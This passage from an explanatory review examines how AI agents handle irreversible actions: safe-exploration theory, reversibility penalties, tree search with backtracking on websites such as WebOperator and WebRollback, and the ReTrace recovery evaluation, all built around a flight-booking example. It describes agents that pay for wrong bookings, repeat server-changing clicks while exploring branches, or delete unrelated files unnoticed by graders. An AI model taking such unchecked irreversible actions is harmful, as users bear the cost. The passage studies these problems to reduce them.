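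A weaker guarantee compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position. An agent in the trap can meet this standard, because no other policy would do better from there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that eventually meet a strong form of this standard in every computable environment. It proves that, for such an agent, any conceivable event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible, provided that the agent can't get near-maximal rewards forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer bring its destruction about. The theorem concerns unlimited time and agents that rule nothing out in advance, so it has little direct relevance to a 30-step booking. The reason behind it is still relevant, because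 an agent that can't rule out a hidden reward behind any action has to keep trying every action.

Optimistic exploration can also fail when there are no traps. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that if some states in the agent's model are unreachable, R-MAX-style algorithms assign them large rewards and keep trying to reach them.

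Cleverer exploration can't solve the two-button problem, because the agent can learn which button is the trap only by pressing one. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. The agent asks when a situation is unlike anything it has seen and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. Its regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than $T$, without resets. But with states described by $n$ dimensions, the regret bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so for $n = 10$, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps. The method also assumes that the agent observes the state. An agent that judged similarity from the screen would not ask for help on a familiar checkout page, even with the wrong date in the cart.

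A language-model agent starts with more information than the agent with two blank buttons. Its training text includes a great deal about online shopping, so it can predict that "Pay now" charges a card. It is usually less certain that the cart is correct.

### The booking in numbers

Suppose the agent has filled the cart for a non-refundable flight, and the cart is correct with probability 0.8. A correct booking earns a reward of 1 and any other outcome earns 0, so paying immediately has an expected reward of 0.8.

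The agent can also open the itinerary panel first. This carries a 2% chance of failure, say because the session expires, but it lets the agent fix a wrong cart 90% of the time. Checking first is therefore worth

$$0.98 \times (0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9) = 0.96$$

Now suppose the airline allows free cancellation and the receipt shows the date. The agent can pay, read the receipt, and cancel and rebook if the date is wrong, again with a 90% chance of getting it right. Paying first is then worth $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$, which is slightly better than checking. The change in the cancellation rule has changed the best action, even though the screens and the agent's knowledge before payment are the same. A cancellation fee would make paying first less attractive, but it would still be better than checking if the fee were less than about 0.1 on this scale. A compensable payment can therefore be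 nearly as good as a reversible one if the compensation is cheap.

These values treat a wrong ticket and an expired session as equally bad, although a wrong ticket can also cost the user the fare. If a wrong booking scores −5 instead of 0, paying at once is worth $0.8 - 0.2 \times 5 = -0.2$. The other two values stay the same as long as the agent never pays for a cart it knows is wrong and cancels any wrong booking it discovers.

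| Plan | Success or failure only | Wrong booking scores −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once, no refund | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Check, then pay | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Pay, read the receipt, cancel free if wrong | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A success-or-failure score leaves out the difference between the two columns. This does no harm in the example, because checking beats paying at once in both columns, but it does when the agent is more confident. Checking is worthwhile until the agent is about 97.8% sure of the cart under the success score alone, and until it is about 99.7% sure with the penalty. An agent that is 99% sure would get 0.99 for paying at once and 0.979 for checking, so training on the success score would teach it to skip the check. With the penalty, paying at once is worth only 0.94, so checking is better.

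Checking can be worthwhile even when the agent can't repair a mistake. Suppose the right flight has sold out, so the agent can't correct a wrong cart. Checking then lowers the success rate from 0.80 to 0.784 because of the 2% risk, but it lets the agent decline to pay when the cart is wrong. With the penalty included, the expected value is 0.784 with the check and −0.2 without it.

### Judging reversibility from a model

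In the example, someone supplied the cancellation rule and all the probabilities. An exploring agent needs a source for them, and the classical proposals for safe exploration differ mainly in which source they use. The four main proposals were all tested in simulators or games that the researchers could restart at will.

Moldovan and Abbeel start from a belief $\beta$ about how the environment behaves, and allow only exploration from which the agent can probably get home. Imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if some return policy $\pi_r$ would then bring the agent back to its home state $s_0$ with probability at least $\delta$:

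$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\!\left[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\,\right] \ge \delta$$

Here $P$ stands for the uncertain transition probabilities, $S_T$ is the state at the moment of recall, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent reaches home and 0 if it doesn't. Among the policies that satisfy this condition, the agent picks the one expected to yield the most reward and new information.

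The condition requires a single return policy for all the worlds the agent considers possible. The agent might know that one of two forms on the airline's site cancels a booking and the other forfeits the money, but not which is which. A way back exists, but the agent would find it only half the time, so the booking is safe only at the level 0.5. A list of safe and unsafe actions would also be insufficient, because the same action in the same state can be part of both a safe and an unsafe policy.

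Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quick to check. It replaces the uncertain dynamics with their average and subtracts a correction for the uncertainty. In one of their grid worlds, this condition overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary but preserves the $\delta$-safety guarantee.

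Their first tests used grids in which each square had a height. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level, so it could get trapped in pits. An explorer based on R-MAX got stuck, and the safe explorer uncovered more of the map. They then used real elevation data to simulate a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. Unrestricted exploration reduced the entropy of the rover's height map by 3,214 units before the rover got stuck in a crater. Safe exploration reduced it by 7,680 units at $\delta = 0.98$, 12,660 at $\delta = 0.90$ and 35,975 at $\delta = 0.70$. Caution can thus help exploration by keeping the rover from getting stuck, but the strictest safe setting yielded the least information of the three. The loosest allowed a 30% chance that the rover would never return, and a risk that high would hardly be acceptable for an agent making a payment.

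Being able to return isn't enough, because the route may be dangerous. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined a safety limit with the return condition on Martian terrain. A version with only the safety limit soon reached a spot with no safe path onwards, while a version with only the return condition treated every state as reachable.

The rover has a large advantage over a web agent because satellite data gives it a rough map and its camera measures a slope before it drives there. To have comparable knowledge of a website, an agent would need calibrated probabilities for what each button does on the server. A language model can guess these, but the guarantee holds only under the agent's initial belief.

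Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, charge the agent for lost options instead of forbidding actions. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state has departed from it, and $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty. A crude choice of $d$ is 1 if the agent can no longer reach the baseline and 0 if it can. The penalty is then the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages the loss over all states:

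$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\!\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

$R(x;y)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it can't (a discounted version assigns lower values to longer routes). An action that cuts off 5 of 100 states reachable from the baseline gets a penalty of 0.05, and one that cuts off 60 gets a penalty of 0.60.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of the two in small grid worlds. In one, where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a diner, relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline led the agent to take the dish off the belt, since eating it was irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, some versions of the penalty led it to collect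 the reward and put the vase back to be broken. A third baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action, avoided both problems. In a world with a box to push aside, the crude measure failed under every baseline because pushing the box in any direction was irreversible. Relative reachability steered the agent away from the corner where the box would get stuck.

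These agents needed a "do nothing" action, a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing, and estimates of reachability between all pairs of states. The researchers also tuned $\beta$ for each world using a performance score hidden from the agent. Nobody has that model or score for a live airline site, where doing nothing may let the fare expire.

Such a penalty also does little to discourage wrong bookings in particular, because paying for the wrong flight cuts off about as many states as paying for the right one. Suppose either payment incurs a penalty of 0.5. Paying at once is then worth 0.30. An agent that checks first pays only when the cart is right, so its value falls to 0.48. The advantage of checking is 0.18, barely more than the 0.16 without any penalty. Scoring a wrong booking at −5 instead raises the advantage to 1.16. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states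 by how much people value them, which would address this problem, but someone would have to supply the weights.

### Learning reversibility from experience

An agent without a model can try to learn how to return to its starting state. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy, which has its own reward, tries to return to the starting state. Before taking an action proposed by the forward policy, the agent checks the reset policy's value for that action, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$. If the value is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. With a reset reward of 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the probability of returning. After a set number of failed returns, the agent requests a hard reset from outside.

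In a small grid with inescapable squares, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of hard resets by 78% without adding to the steps needed to solve the task. Eysenbach and colleagues also used five simulated control tasks. In one, where a pusher could knock a puck out of its workspace, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half the hard resets, though it learned more slowly. In another, a running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a higher reward because it spent less time stranded at the bottom.

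Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. For a payment button on a live site, that means making real purchases. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad and assumes that the agent can reset from at least one state with the maximum reward. A non-refundable booking violates that assumption because the agent succeeds only after making a payment it can't undo.

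The reset policy also needs a way to detect success. In simulation, the researchers measured the distance to the starting state. They suggest that an agent has left no trace if it can't distinguish the state after a reset from the state before the task. This test works poorly on a website, where the home page looks the same after the agent has charged a card. Experiments are needed to determine how well current agents can return to the starting state without a reset.

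Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, identify irreversible transitions without attempting resets. If two events always occur in the same order, there is probably an irreversible step between them. The researchers train a network on shuffled pairs of observations from recorded runs to predict which came first. If its confidence in the order exceeds a threshold, they classify the transition as irreversible.

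Let $\phi_\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ returns to $s$ after taking $a$, and let $\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that $s$ comes after the state to which $a$ leads. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi_\pi(s,a)$$

so a very low estimate means that this policy rarely returns. A different policy might still do so. To rule that out they assume that $\pi$ takes every action with probability at least $\rho$ in every state. An action that some policy can reverse within $K$ steps then has $\bar\phi_\pi \ge \rho^K/2$. For long routes back this says very little. In one of their examples from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, undoing a single push takes at least 17 moves. With $\rho = 0.1$ the bound is $5 \times 10^{-18}$, far too small for a network to estimate. The method worked in Sokoban anyway, presumably because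 the network generalised across similar positions.

The agent can use the estimate as a penalty or as a veto that rejects an action and samples another. With the penalty, a standard agent learned to solve all 1,000 levels in a Sokoban set. With the veto, an agent learned to cross a lawn by the stone path without ever spoiling the grass during training, but the estimator behind the veto had learned from recordings of a random agent that was free to take any action in a simulation. The veto also let a random policy balance a pole, seemingly indefinitely, in episodes of up to 50,000 steps, while two standard learning methods reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

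The method needs no labels and no model of the environment, but it needs varied recordings and a well-chosen threshold. If the threshold is too low, the agent overlooks irreversible actions, and if it is too high, the agent may fail to learn the task. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that a single threshold works poorly in mixed environments, and that sampling pairs within a fixed time window misses longer routes back. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that the method has no formal regret guarantee.

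Hidden state is probably a bigger obstacle for web agents. If an agent books two flights in one run, it sees a checkout page both before and after the first payment, and a network that reads screenshots would count this as evidence that the payment is reversible. If every run ends at the confirmation page, the recordings contain no refunds, and a refundable fare looks as final as a non-refundable one.

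### When the irreversible step is the task

Users ask agents to send, pay and submit, so an agent that avoids irreversible actions may be useless. Strict vetoes do have this problem. If home is the state before a non-refundable payment, then at $\delta = 1$ Moldovan and Abbeel's condition excludes every policy that pays. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, where a rule that the starting state must stay reachable forbids breaking the eggs, however large the reward. With a penalty instead of a veto, a large enough reward can still justify the action. Grinsztajn and colleagues recommend their veto where irreversible behaviour should never occur, and their penalty where it may be worthwhile.

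A better use of reversibility is to decide when to act and what to find out first. In the booking example, the agent that checks still pays in 96% of runs, but one step later and knowing the date. An agent that never pays has a value of 0. The extra step would be worthwhile even if opening the panel failed 18% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to information from the user. Zhai and colleagues study instructions that change while the agent is working. They show that once an irreversible action conflicts with the new instruction, no planner can fully satisfy that instruction. This follows almost directly from their definition of irreversible, but it supports their advice to put irreversible steps late in a workflow. Suppose a trip takes 12 steps to arrange and the user has a 1% chance of changing the destination at each step. If the agent pays at step 3 instead of step 12, there is about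 an 8.6% chance that the user changes the destination in the nine steps after payment. Some agents that search websites already hold back destructive actions for similar reasons.

Waiting is risky too, since another customer may take the seat, so it makes sense only while the agent can still learn something that might change its decision. If no screen shows the date, the agent gains nothing by looking at the page again. With a score of −5 for a wrong booking and 0 for stopping, it should then pay only if it is more than 83% sure of the cart. At 80% it should stop and ask the user, who can take the role of the mentor in Plaut and colleagues' model.

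## Experiments on search with backtracking on websites

Tree search lets an agent try several ways of continuing a task and keep the best one. At each state the model proposes a few actions, a scoring function rates either the actions or the pages they lead to, and the agent follows the most promising branch. If the branch goes badly, the agent backtracks, returning to an earlier state to try something else. The frontier is the set of untried options the agent may still return to. In best-first search, the agent always takes the highest-scoring option in the frontier, even if it is on a different branch.

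On the airline's site, a results page for the wrong month should get a low score if the scorer detects the error, and the agent can then go back to the calendar. A chess program can restore an earlier position directly, but a web agent has to get back through page loads and clicks, or have someone reset the site. If the agent has already paid, reopening the calendar doesn't return the money. Some agents avoid these problems by searching over predicted pages, but the agents in these experiments execute the actions on each branch they explore.

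### Returning by reset and replay

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested best-first search on two benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites that imitate popular kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. VisualWebArena adds 910 tasks that require the agent to interpret images. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the actions and scored each state from screenshots, giving 1 for a success, 0.5 for a failure that might still lead to success and 0 for any other failure. The search used the average of 20 such scores for each state. At each step, it examined up to 20 states, at most five actions deep, before the agent committed to the best path found.

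To return to a state, the program resets the environment and repeats every action that led there. The browser's back button would be faster but can lose the scroll position and any text typed into a form. Each visit to a state four actions deep therefore takes a reset and four actions, so 20 visits take 20 resets and 80 actions. The search can also require up to 20 times as many model calls.

Search raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena. In both cases the agent could take at most five actions. This limit doesn't seem to have hurt the agent without search much, since a similar GPT-4o agent allowed 30 actions reached only 19.8% on VisualWebArena.

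On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues also tried a simpler way to use the extra computation, in which the agent completed several independent runs and the scoring function picked the best. The success rate levelled off at about 30% with more runs, compared with 37.0% for search and 24.5% for a single run. This method is also riskier on a live site, because every run has to finish before the scorer can compare them, so an agent asked to make one booking could make and pay for several.

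The results depended heavily on the quality of the scores. With one judgement per state instead of 20, search solved only 28.5% of the same tasks. With the benchmark's own grader as the scorer, it solved 43.5%. Better recognition of success would therefore help, but even a perfect test for success left more than half the tasks unsolved. For many of these, the agent presumably never proposed the right actions or needed more than five actions. The grader also gives no credit for partial progress, so its scores do little to guide the search before a task is complete.

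These experiments depend on being able to reset the site and on actions having the same effect each time. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that an order on a shopping site is hard to undo, and suggest using a classifier to keep such actions out of the search. The agent could still pay for a flight after the search, but it couldn't use the search to check whether paying was right.

### How WebOperator handles lasting changes

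WebOperator (Dihan et al., December 2025) keeps destructive actions, meaning those that change persistent state, in the search but treats them differently from safe ones.

Each round of WebOperator starts with GPT-4o proposing up to three actions from three different prompts. The program rejects actions that can't work, such as clicking a disabled button, and merges duplicates. A process reward model (here GPT-4o with a checklist of subgoals) then scores each action before the agent executes it, so WebOperator can compare "Pay now" with other options without clicking it. Koh and colleagues scored states that the agent had already reached, which is harmless when the action opens a menu but not when it makes a payment.

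The program then predicts which actions are destructive, mostly from the type of page element. Clicks on links and most other elements count as safe. A click on a button counts as destructive unless the button opens a pop-up or its label suggests something harmless, such as "back" or "search". Filling in a field and pressing Enter also counts as destructive. The published algorithm classifies every action as safe if the user isn't logged in, so it would classify "Pay now" as safe on an airline site that allows guest bookings.

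A selection rule uses these labels to choose the agent's next action. It generally chooses safe actions before destructive ones, and it postpones ending the run until the model has proposed stopping often enough. When the frontier exceeds its limit of four actions, the program drops all destructive actions except the highest-scoring one, because executing one would make the others useless.

After an action, WebOperator checks its guess against the HTTP requests the browser sent. GET requests normally retrieve data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests normally change it. If the action triggered a data-changing request, WebOperator discards all earlier states and makes the current page the root of a new search tree, which is the right response to a non-refundable payment.

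However, websites do not always follow the conventions for request types. Some change data through GET requests, for example when a user follows a link to unsubscribe or confirm a booking. WebOperator would then keep a tree of states that may no longer exist. Other sites use POST for searches or for logging what visitors do, which would make WebOperator discard a tree that is still valid. On a site that logs every click this way, WebOperator could almost never backtrack.

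About 37% of the actions flagged beforehand were later classified as destructive based on their request type. Most warnings were therefore false alarms, but a false alarm only postpones an action. The 37% doesn't show how many destructive actions the first check missed, which would be more useful to know. It also measures only how well two rules of thumb agree. Researchers host WebArena's sites themselves, so they could compare the database before and after each action to see what actually changed.

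### Jumping back and rehearsing the route

WebOperator also avoids resetting the site and replaying the whole run. It records a page as a checkpoint if its URL differs from the previous page's and it looks the same after a reload. To return to a state, the agent opens the nearest checkpoint and repeats only the actions after it. To return to a half-completed passenger form, for example, it would open the form's URL and retype the names without repeating the flight search.

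The agent first tries this return in a second browser tab. Before each repeated action, the program compares the current page with a snapshot from the first visit. It checks only the element the agent is about to use and some of the elements around it, because an exact comparison would often fail on pages with changing content. If these elements don't match, the program closes the new tab and chooses another option from the frontier. If every comparison succeeds, the agent continues in the new tab.

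The rehearsal protects the page in the original tab, but it can still change data on the server. If clicking a link adds a bag to the booking, repeating the click in another tab may add a second bag. The program would classify the click as safe because its target is a link, and if the site uses a GET request, the later check would also miss it.

A matching snapshot also doesn't mean that the server is in the same state. Suppose the agent reaches checkout with the right date, then explores another branch, where a link changes the date stored in the cart. When the agent returns to checkout, the date is hidden inside the closed panel, so the snapshot matches and the agent can pay for a flight on the wrong date. Dihan and colleagues describe the rehearsal as a reliable backup when the destructive-action checks fail, but it can't detect a change that doesn't appear in the compared part of the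 page.

### What the scores say about search

WebOperator solved 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-4o, compared with the 19.2% that Koh and colleagues reported, but much of that difference has little to do with search. Dihan and colleagues copied the other agents' scores from the original papers, which used different prompts and budgets. For example, WebOperator was limited to 20 steps per task, whereas Koh and colleagues allowed 20 states at every step. WebOperator also retrieves examples from a database of earlier runs on WebArena's own sites. ScribeAgent, which doesn't use tree search, scored 53.0% in the same table, about 13 tasks fewer than WebOperator.

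The score rose from 24.4% with a budget of five steps to 42.7% with ten and 54.6% with 20. Some of this increase would have occurred without backtracking, since an agent with five steps can't finish a ten-step task even if it makes no mistakes.

The ablation is a better test. Dihan and colleagues added the parts of WebOperator one at a time, using WebArena-lite, a selection of 155 tasks, so each task is worth 0.65 percentage points. The table leaves out some intermediate versions, and the task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

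| Version, each including the parts above it | Tasks solved | Success rate | Actions proposed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 74 | 47.74% | 9.30 |
| Filters for unavailable and invalid actions | 83 | 53.55% | 8.67 |
| Several varied proposals, duplicates merged | 85 | 54.84% | 25.30 |
| Plain tree search | 80 | 51.61% | 24.79 |
| Destructive-action handling and checkpoints | 80 | 51.61% | 27.09 |
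| Selection rule | 91 | 58.71% | 29.67 |
| Trial replay in a second tab | 93 | 60.00% | 31.34 |

Without search, the agent solved 85 tasks. Plain tree search reduced this to 80, and adding checkpoints and handling for destructive actions did not raise the total. Compared with plain search, the agent with these additions solved four more of the 19 forum tasks, returning to its level without search, but four fewer of the 26 map tasks. The map site is read-only, so WebOperator's handling of destructive actions is unlikely to explain the loss. Either the checkpoints hurt performance or the results vary by several tasks from run to run.

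The selection rule brought the largest gain, 11 tasks. It relies on the destructive labels, so the labels may be useful even though handling destructive actions didn't help by itself. But the rule also makes the agent slower to stop, and that alone may explain many of the 11 tasks. Testing the two effects separately could settle this. Trial replay then added two tasks, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

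Overall, the complete system solved eight more tasks than the version without search. The strength of this evidence depends on how many individual tasks had different outcomes, which the totals don't show. For example, if 14 tasks changed from failure to success and six changed the other way, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The complete system also solved ten more tasks than the filtered single-action agent, but it proposed 3.6 times as many actions.

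On the full benchmark, about 40% of the successful runs included at least one backtrack, and fewer than 3% included five or more. Some of the runs that backtracked could have succeeded without search, because an agent may backtrack from a branch that would also have worked, and an agent without search can often correct a mistake by navigating normally.

Backtracking also helps little when the agent can't tell which step to change. In one forum task, entering a web address in an optional-looking field caused a server error, but the error appeared only after the agent had filled in the title and text and submitted the post. The agent could return to the form, but the generic error page didn't identify the field, and after repeated attempts the agent failed.

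### Going back on live sites

*Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler method, often called WebRollback, on real websites, which the researchers couldn't reset. The agent normally takes one action at a time. After each action, the model decides whether to continue or go back, and if so, to which earlier page. The browser then reloads that page's recorded address.

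They compared this with an agent that used no explicit rollback and with best-first search in the style of Koh and colleagues. They tested four language models on two sets of live tasks, ran each comparison three times and limited every agent to 16 steps. GPT-4o graded the runs. Rollback had the highest rate of full success in all eight comparisons, beating the agent without rollback by about one to seven points. Several of these gains were no larger than the variation between runs, but their consistency is encouraging.

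Best-first search beat the agent without rollback in only four of the eight comparisons. It also changed branches more often than the rollback agent, for example 8.1 times per task compared with 5.0 with Llama 3.3 on Mind2Web-Live. Zhang, Fang and colleagues explain that a page on the way to the goal may not look promising, so the agent leaves it for one that looks better. This is a consequence of delayed reward. In the flight booking, a blank passenger form may look less like progress than a page full of suitable flights. These results and the drop in WebOperator's ablation suggest that plain best-first search does not reliably improve performance when steps are limited.

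Reloading an address restores even less than replay does. It can lose text in an unfinished form, and it leaves changes on the server in place. Zhang, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't undo irreversible changes. The live tests of WebOperator are uninformative about such changes because most of the 129 tasks were on reference and information sites such as ArXiv and Wolfram Alpha. WebOperator solved 63.57% of the tasks, compared with 48.84% for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search, but the two agents differ in much more than search.

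Other rollback methods can restore more because they control the machine the agent works on. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistake. It also describes DeltaBox, which restores the files and running processes in an agent's sandbox. Neither method can undo changes on an outside server, such as an airline's. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and methods that undo outside effects such as payments were even rarer.

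### Newer search agents

More recent work has changed what the agent searches over. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-MCTS*, search over short plans such as "filter results by price" instead of individual clicks. Their method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which balances plans that have scored well against plans it has rarely tried. From state $s$, it chooses the plan $p$ with the highest value of

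$$Q(s,p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,p)}}$$

Here $Q(s,p)$ is the plan's average score so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(s,p)$ is the number of times the search has tried the plan, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. If $c = 1$ and the search has visited a state nine times, a plan it has tried eight times with an average score of 0.6 gets a value of about 1.12, while a plan it has tried once with a score of 0.3 gets about 1.78. The search therefore tries the plan with the lower average score again. This is sensible when a trial takes little time or computation and can be undone, but the formula has no term for the harm a trial might do.

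In Plan-MCTS, the agent executes each plan before scoring it. A plan scores zero if the agent failed to carry it out, and otherwise its score is an estimate of progress towards the goal. With GPT-5-mini on WebArena, Plan-MCTS reached 55.3%, compared with 45.8% for the same kind of search over single actions, a gap of 9.5 points or about 77 tasks. Searching over plans also reduced the number of actions the agent executed. All versions ran in the same environment, which makes this comparison fairer than one based on scores copied from elsewhere. The results show that plans are better than single actions as units of search, but they don't show how much search itself adds, because the comparison doesn't include the same agent without search.

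Newer planning methods don't consistently improve results either. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) organises a task as a tree of subgoals and alternatives and replans after failures. On 281 WebArena tasks with the model Kimi-K2, it scored 40.1%, while AgentOccam scored 39.9% and took less time.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and stronger models may gain less from search because they make fewer mistakes, or more because they score pages better. Current results don't show which. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 62.3% on 300 new tasks for the best agents, which used GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in general coding tools. It doesn't describe any of these agents as using tree search. The tasks differ from WebArena's, so the score can't be compared directly with WebOperator's 54.6%.

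Kerboua and colleagues also point out that WebArena keeps server data from one task to the next, so an agent's changes can affect later tasks. This could be a particular problem for search agents, which execute actions on branches they later abandon. Returning the browser to its starting page would leave the changes from those branches on the server. WebArena-Pro restores each site's data before every task, so an abandoned branch can't affect the next task, though it can still affect later steps of the same task.

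## Experiments on recovering from errors

The search agents went back to earlier states by resetting a site, replaying actions or reloading an address. On a desktop, an agent working on someone's files often has none of these options. If it overwrites the wrong paragraph, it has to undo the change or retype the old text from memory. Bang and colleagues built ReTrace, an evaluation method that measures how well agents recover from such mistakes. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work such as spreadsheets, slides and email, and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. About 87% of OSWorld's tasks and 79% of WindowsAgentArena's take place outside a browser. The researchers reset the machines to set up each test, but the agents had to recover by their own actions.

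### When a state counts as restored

Two states can differ even when their screenshots match, as the earlier example of the hidden configuration file showed. Bang and colleagues therefore base their test on predictive state representations, which Michael Littman and Richard Sutton described in 2001. These describe a state by what would happen under each possible sequence of future actions, rather than by what is in memory or on disk. The changed file counts as a difference because some sequence of actions opens a program that reads it.

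Nobody can try every sequence. ReTrace tries one, the rest of a run that has already succeeded. Suppose this run passed through a target state with screenshot $o_k$ and then continued with the actions $a_k, \ldots, a_n$. The agent goes off course, tries to get back, and ends in a state $\hat{s}$ with screenshot $\hat{o}$. ReTrace counts the target as restored if

$$g\big(F(\hat{s};\, a_k, \ldots, a_n)\big) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{SSIM}(\hat{o}, o_k) \ge 0.99$$

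Here $F$ is the state that results from replaying the remaining actions, and $g$ is the benchmark's own grader. The left-hand condition is the replay check, and the right-hand condition is the screenshot check. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of two images and averages the results; identical images score 1.

The screenshot check can miss small differences even when they are visible. A field of 100 by 30 pixels covers about 0.15% of the screens used for OSWorld. If the field showed the wrong month, the average would stay above 0.99. The replay check would still catch the mistake if the remaining actions led to a booking for the wrong month.

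The replay check can give wrong results too, because it uses one sequence of actions and one grader. If the agent deletes an unrelated photo while it is off course, the replay can still complete the task, and a grader that checks only the task will pass it. ReTrace would then count the state as restored even though the photo is gone. The replay check can also be too strict. If a list has scrolled slightly, the replayed clicks may land on the wrong items, although an agent looking at the screen could easily continue.

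### Making the errors

Bang and colleagues tested five agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B are general models, while EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B had extra training for computer use. Each agent first attempted the benchmark tasks, and the researchers picked steps from its successful runs as targets. They then replayed each run's actions three times and kept only the runs that succeeded every time.

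About 64% of the targets survived this filter. On OSWorld the share was 70–73% for four of the agents, but only 18% for UI-TARS. The filter is necessary because if a replay sometimes fails by chance, a failure after recovery doesn't show that the agent left something wrong. It is imperfect, though, since a sequence that works 80% of the time still has about a 51% chance of passing three replays.

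The filter also removes many of the situations in which recovery is hardest. For example, few bookings recorded on a live airline site would succeed three times in a row. The results therefore apply to stable software and tasks the agent can already do.

Next, the researchers returned each machine to the target state and told the same model to do something unrelated to the task. It took one action in the short version and up to five in the long version. GPT-5.4 was allowed two actions in the short version because it usually began by taking a screenshot. The researchers kept only the cases in which the grader then reported failure. This is a weak requirement because a half-finished task would usually fail anyway.

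These errors differ from most real mistakes. The instructions were to cause a drastic change of scene, whereas an agent that clicks the wrong month sees a normal results page. In the short version, the researchers also discarded errors that left the screen looking very similar. This excludes errors that change only a hidden file, although hidden changes could still accompany visible ones. The errors are also at most five steps old, whereas Hu and colleagues found a median of 17 steps.

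The agent had already reached every target once, so each target is reachable from the start of the task, but it may not be reachable after the error. If the agent emptied the recycle bin, for example, there might be no way to restore the files, and failing to recover would not be evidence of poor skill.

### How often people agree with the test

Twelve people judged samples of the recovered states. For each of three alternative tests, Bang and colleagues picked 50 cases in which the alternative disagreed with ReTrace. People sided with ReTrace 82% of the time when the alternative left out the screenshot check, and 63% of the time when it left out the replay check. When the alternative was GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, they sided with ReTrace 54% of the time, too close to an even split to show that either was better.

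ReTrace accepts a state only if it passes both checks, so its result differs from that of the replay check alone only when a state replays correctly but looks wrong. The 82% is the share of these states that people also rejected. People also rejected 63% of the states that looked right but failed the replay.

A further analysis used cases in which the two checks disagreed but the human judges agreed with each other. ReTrace matched the human verdict in 81.2% of them, the screenshot check alone in 61.2% and the replay check alone in 38.8%. This is weak evidence for combining the checks, because ReTrace rejects every state on which they disagree, and a rule that always answered "not restored" would also have scored 81.2% on these cases.

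Human judgments are also a poor standard for detecting hidden changes. The judges followed guidelines that made visual similarity the main evidence, although they could also read the record of actions. Someone comparing screenshots could easily accept a state with the wrong configuration file. Some of the 37% may be such oversights, and others may be replays that failed for unrelated reasons. The judges agreed with each other 82% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45, which is usually considered moderate.

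### Agents left alone and agents told to go back

In the implicit condition, the agent kept working on the original task after the error. In the explicit condition, it received a screenshot of the target state and an instruction to return to it. The table gives the number of one-step errors in each test set and, for OSWorld, how often agents in the implicit condition ended in the target state. The percentages are averages over three sampled sets.

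| Agent | Cases, OSWorld | Cases, WindowsAgentArena | Restored, up to 2 steps | Restored, up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
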